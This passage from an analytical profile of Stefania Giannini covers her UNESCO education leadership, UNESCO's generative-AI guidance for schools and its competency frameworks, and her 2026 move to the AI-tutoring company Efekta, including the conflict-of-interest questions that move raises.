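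UNESCO then took on much of the follow-up. In its 2024–25 draft budget, it promised countries more help in carrying out their commitments and monitoring them. The summit also produced the Digital Transformation Collaborative, a group within the Coalition that advises governments on national plans for digital education. The group was a response to the failure of many national learning platforms built during the pandemic closures. By UNESCO's account, one in three no longer worked. Egypt was the first country to take part. National planning is more sensible than adding short-term pilot projects, but Egypt would still have to carry out a plan before its schools could benefit.

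The Greening Education Partnership also came out of the summit. UNESCO had found in 2021 that only about half of 100 national curriculum frameworks mentioned climate change. The partnership encourages countries to teach the subject, train teachers in it, run schools more sustainably and involve local communities. In 2024 UNESCO issued a standard for "green" schools and guidance on what pupils should learn at each age.

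UNESCO wrote in 2023 that the partnership had already produced "impressive commitments at national level". The results recorded so far are commitments and guidance. A country can add climate change to its curriculum fairly quickly, but finding out whether pupils understand it better requires testing them over several years. Money was also limited. The same draft budget set aside about $3 million over two years for an environmental education programme shared between UNESCO's sectors, though the Education Sector could also draw on other funds.

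### Progress on SDG 4

Progress on the goal was poor during Giannini's term. UNESCO's 2024 *Global Education Monitoring Report* put the number of children and young people out of school at 251 million, only about 1% lower than in 2015. UNESCO raised the estimate to 272 million in 2025. Most of the increase came from updated population data rather than from children leaving school, but it left the world even further from the target.

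Many schools also lacked the infrastructure for digital education. According to the Coalition's 2024 report, up to a quarter of primary schools had no electricity, and only 40% had an internet connection, compared with 65% of upper secondary schools.

Giannini can't fairly be held responsible for these numbers. Governments pay for schools and run them, and her term included the largest interruption to schooling on record. For the same reason, she can claim only limited credit where countries improved. Her sector's effect is easiest to see in what it produced directly, such as data, guidance, meetings and partnerships.

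### The succession in 2026

Azoulay's second term ended in November 2025. Khaled El-Enany, a former Egyptian minister of tourism and antiquities, began a four-year term as Director-General on 15 November, according to a UNESCO release reposted by CSSP-JNU (2025). The first notice advertising Giannini's post, UNESCO's *Assistant Director-General for Education* (2025), appeared on 2 December with a deadline of 2 January.

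UNESCO advertised the post again on 2 February, with a new deadline of 3 March. It did the same for the head of culture, with the same deadline, in *Assistant Director-General for Culture (Re-advertisement)* (2026). Both notices offered a renewable two-year contract.

UNESCO's events calendar lists a farewell drink for the Assistant Director-General for Education (ADG/ED) at headquarters on 25 March (UNESCO, *ADG/ED's farewell drink*, 2026). In early April El-Enany appointed Qun Chen, a Chinese physicist and education specialist, to the post (CGTN, 2026). Chen had begun his academic career at East China Normal University in Shanghai, according to ICHEI's *Professor Qun Chen appointed as UNESCO Assistant Director-General for Education* (2026). There appears to be no published explanation of why Giannini left.

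## Artificial intelligence at UNESCO, and the move to Efekta

Generative AI became a large part of Giannini's work in 2023. UNESCO had a declaration on AI and education from 2019 and guidance for policymakers from 2021, but both came before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Eight months later, *Generative AI and the future of education* (Giannini, 2023) set out what she thought schools and governments should do.

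### The textbook argument

Her main argument was a comparison with textbooks. In most countries, she wrote, a new textbook needed far more time, steps and permissions to reach a classroom than a generative AI tool, which often needed no approval at all. Education authorities usually check teaching materials for accuracy, suitability for the pupils' age, teaching method, and cultural and social fit, including bias. In many places teachers, school leaders and civil society groups review them too. Giannini wanted AI products presented as educational to pass similar tests before schools used them widely, along with additional tests that reflected their complexity and reach.

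She also wrote that leaving the checking to the companies would create "an unacceptable conflict of interest", so education ministries would have to build their own expertise, probably with the help of technology regulators. Governments had little such expertise, and she cited a finding that fewer than 1% of new PhD graduates in AI went to work for them. She didn't mention in the essay that her own former ministry had refused to release the code of its teacher-transfer software.

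Until such checks existed, Giannini favoured caution. She pointed out that governments had often slowed or paused the use of a technology while research on it continued, and that schools had not immediately welcomed the internet or mobile phones. She worried particularly about children because they are easier to manipulate than adults. In August she repeated the textbook comparison in a Euronews opinion piece, *Is it fair that a new textbook requires far more approval* (2023).

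The comparison with textbook approval works best for products that a school or ministry chooses to buy, and less well for a chatbot that pupils open on their own phones without any education authority's approval. Chatbots are also harder to check. A committee can read every page of a textbook, and the text then stays the same, but a chatbot can answer each pupil differently and its supplier can change the underlying model after approval. A comparable check would have to test large samples of answers and repeat the tests after each major update. Giannini acknowledged some of this when she called the textbook procedures "early, if rudimentary, blueprints", but she did not say how the new checks would work.

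She also expected people to promote AI for places where schools barely function and teachers are scarce or badly paid. She wrote that it might be "a piece of" the solution there, but that the main needs were still well-run schools and enough teachers with proper training and pay. She recalled how badly education had suffered when it moved online during the pandemic, which the UNESCO study *An Ed-Tech Tragedy?* examined two months later.

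Parts of the essay go beyond schools. As a linguist, Giannini was struck that machines could now at least imitate advanced language, which until recently only humans had. She noted that a search engine lists pages mostly written by people, while a chatbot gives one answer that sounds more authoritative and can't be traced to any person. She feared that a few companies' models would dominate what people know. She also asked whether such systems might one day become sentient or want more autonomy. She thought artificial general intelligence, which she described as machines surpassing people across broad areas of thought, might come soon. She called aligning AI with human values "an urgent undertaking", and near the end she cited experts' warnings that human survival may be at stake. She gave these larger risks only a few sentences and proposed no policy for them outside education.

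### The 2023 survey

In spring 2023, UNESCO surveyed more than 450 schools and universities and found that fewer than 10% had an institutional policy or formal guidance on generative AI. It publicised the result in May, around the time of an online meeting of more than 40 education ministers, according to UN News' *UNESCO unveils new AI roadmap for classrooms*.

DJS Research's *Less than 10% of educational institutions have formal guidance on generative AI* (2023) notes that the respondents belonged to UNESCO's networks of associated schools and university chairs. The figure therefore can't represent schools worldwide. Members of these networks may have been quicker than most to write a policy, in which case the true share was even lower. ChatGPT was only about six months old at the time, so the lack of rules is not very surprising. The World Economic Forum (2024) was still citing the survey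 the following January, but the results date from early 2023 and are weak evidence about schools today.

### The guidance and the competency frameworks

UNESCO published its *Guidance for generative AI in education and research* on 7 September 2023. Fengchun Miao, who led UNESCO's work on AI in education, and Wayne Holmes of University College London wrote it. According to Government Technology, the 48-page document warned of a widening digital divide, weak protection for copyrighted work and the public's lack of control over AI. A summary by Beijing Normal University adds that new tools were arriving faster than many countries could adapt their rules, which left users' privacy exposed and schools unprepared to check the products.

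The guidance asked governments to protect personal data, apply copyright law to AI-generated material, train teachers and set a minimum age for users. It proposed a minimum age of 13. OpenAI's terms already excluded younger children from ChatGPT, so the main effect of the proposal would have been to make governments enforce a company's existing rule. The guidance also said suppliers should use trustworthy data and models, label AI-generated content, be open about their products' limits and give users a way to complain.

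Giannini led the sector that produced the guidance, and she promoted it. According to Asia Business Outlook, she said at its release that UNESCO was "struggling to align the speed of education system transformation" with the speed of technical change.

Two competency frameworks followed in September 2024. Miao wrote the one for students with Kelly Shiohira and Natalie Lao, and the one for teachers with Mutlu Cukurova. The student framework lists 12 competencies in four areas: a human-centred outlook, ethics, AI techniques and their uses, and the design of AI systems. In each area, students progress from understanding to applying to creating. The teacher framework has 15 competencies and adds teaching with AI and using it for professional development. In it, Giannini writes that teachers "urgently need to be empowered" to understand AI's technical, ethical and pedagogical sides (quoted in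 the Raspberry Pi Foundation's *UNESCO’s International Day of Education 2025*, 2025).

All three documents are advisory. Their influence is hard to trace because a government ministry can borrow from a framework without formally adopting it.

### Her later statements

In September 2024 Giannini was still speaking about AI in broad terms. According to The Hitavada's *AI can transform lives but poses threat if mishandled*, she took up a comparison of AI with the discovery of fire, in which AI could transform health care, work, transport and schools but was dangerous if mishandled.

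In September 2025, Giannini opened UNESCO's Digital Learning Week in Paris. *Reflections from UNESCO Digital Week 2025* (Zengin, 2025), an attendee's account, lists the five priorities she set out: sustainable digital infrastructure, safety and ethics, teachers as irreplaceable, respect for different cultures and languages, and solidarity between countries. *UNESCO Digital Learning Week 2025* (EfVET, 2025) quotes her as saying that policy choices on investment, teaching, governance and ethics would shape the future of education.

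She also signed the foreword to UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025), a collection of 21 essays. It describes a child in Ghana practising algebra with an AI tutor on WhatsApp, a British teenager confiding in an AI companion, and an AI avatar of a professor teaching whole classes at a Korean university. Giannini wrote that the evidence so far was mixed. With the right infrastructure, AI might give every pupil and teacher a personal assistant, but it also risked weakening critical thinking and deepening inequality, and it raised unanswered questions about privacy and national control of data. She warned that education was becoming "a battleground for commercial frontier AI models".

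The book presents a range of views. The linguist Emily Bender argues that schools don't have to accept AI as inevitable, and another contributor is an IBM executive. Shafika Isaacs of UNESCO led the drafting.

The foreword is more open to AI tutors than the 2023 essay and, unlike the essay, does not discuss human survival. This may only be because a foreword to a book on education has less room for such questions. In January 2026, in one of her last interviews at UNESCO, Giannini spoke about education and peace, the obstacles to SDG 4 and the need for more investment, according to the Education World Forum's *Stefania Giannini, Assistant-Director General Education, UNESCO* (2026).

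After she left, ministers and representatives of 23 countries adopted a declaration at the 2026 Digital Learning Week, China Education Daily (2026) reported. The declaration called for AI systems that can be audited and switched off, and for teachers to be trained before the systems are introduced.

### Efekta and her new post

Giannini joined Efekta in April 2026, within weeks of her farewell at UNESCO. Education First (EF), a large private education company, spun off Efekta in 2022. EF had built an AI system for its own language schools, and the Brazilian government then asked for help with a teacher shortage, according to Computer Weekly's *Nick Clegg-backed company using AI to fill global education gaps* (2026).

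Efekta mainly sells English teaching, but also wants to teach science and mathematics. Its customers include governments, schools, universities, publishers and other companies. It charges about $5 per student a year, which it compares to the price of a textbook. Computer Weekly reported that its product was in use in Brazil, Mexico, the Dominican Republic and Rwanda, with pilots in 15 other countries.

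AI is central to what Efekta offers. Its AI tutor explains lessons to students, guides their practice and gives feedback. Another program shows teachers how each student is doing and drafts worksheets, presentations and lesson plans. A third gives officials results for a school, region or country. Human teachers and AI coaches also lead live online classes together. In 2025 the company offered an earlier version of the tutor, called Addi, to students aged 11 to 17, according to The PIE News' *Education First offshoot Efekta launches AI language program* (2025). Efekta built a version for Rwanda and rural Brazil that works offline and updates when it next has a connection.

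In a press release that April, Efekta (2026) said that more than 4.5 million students and 200,000 teachers were using its platform. Its best-known result is from the Brazilian state of Paraná, where it reports that 750,000 students improved by 32% on the state's English test after two years on the platform. That would be a large gain, but the company doesn't explain in its summary how it calculated the percentage, or compare these students with similar ones who did not use the platform. Part of the rise could come from other changes in the schools or from recovery after the pandemic.

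Efekta announced Giannini's appointment in its *News and Updates* (2026), praising her "transformative reform and strategic partnerships" and saying her vision of accessible, good-quality education "aligns perfectly" with the company's mission. The announcement doesn't describe her duties or quote her on why she took the job.

Efekta depends heavily on agreements with governments, which helps explain the government relations half of her title. The same month, the company set up an advisory board under José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission, whose members included Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and Meta executive. Efekta said the board would help it "engage policymakers and accelerate partnerships". In May the company hosted a dinner for 40 ministers and senior leaders at the Education World Forum in London.

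The research half is less clear, and could mean commissioning studies, working with universities or presenting the company's results. eLearning Africa listed Giannini for a session in Accra in June on whether AI can "actually move the needle", with evidence from large programmes in Brazil and Rwanda. Efekta works in both countries, so its programmes were probably among the examples. She also chaired a plenary there on leadership and ethics in Africa's digital development. In September she visited Harvard for a week, according to her fellowship profile at the Harvard Graduate School of Education.

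### What the move means for her call for public checks

In 2023 Giannini said that education authorities should check AI products independently of the companies that make them. She now works for such a company, in a post that deals with governments. The two positions are compatible, since someone who wants strict public checks can work for a supplier and encourage it to accept them. Her experience could also help Efekta understand what schools need. But the essay's point about conflicts of interest now applies to her own assurances about Efekta's products, so a ministry that followed her 2023 advice would want independent evidence.

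Efekta fits the textbook comparison better than ChatGPT did, because a government buying a product for its schools can examine it first and write conditions into the contract. The company says it follows each country's curriculum guidelines and the principles of the EU's data protection law. Its chief executive, Stephen Hodges, told Computer Weekly that it collects only data on learning and doesn't record students' conversations with the chatbot, except where there are signs of self-harm or distress. He also said a human teacher stays in control of every class.

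These are the company's own assurances, and some need a closer look. Hodges also said that more data helps the company improve its teaching, which gives it a reason to want more. Asked about safeguards against political risks, he said "those conversations have not come up", a notable gap for a product that talks to children in many countries. Giannini herself had written in 2023 that technology is "never ideologically neutral". In June 2026 Efekta announced that it had joined the Learning Cabinet, a selection of education products developed in partnership with UNICEF. This gives buyers an outside opinion, but it can't replace a ministry's own checks on how the product works in its schools.

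Efekta offers governments a way to improve skills "despite teacher shortages or costs", but in 2023 Giannini had warned against treating technology as the answer to such shortages. The company says its software supports teachers and saves them time. In practice, that depends on whether governments that buy the platform keep hiring and training teachers, as she earlier advised, or use it to put off hiring.

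UNESCO did not license educational software, so Giannini has not joined a company she used to regulate. Her value to Efekta more likely lies in her knowledge of education policy and her contacts with ministers. The standards of conduct for international civil servants, which cover UNESCO staff, set general rules for such moves. Former officials should not take improper advantage of their old positions, for example by using confidential information. Serving officials should not try to influence their organisation's decisions for an outside party in the hope of a job there. Nothing in the announcements of her move suggests that she did either.
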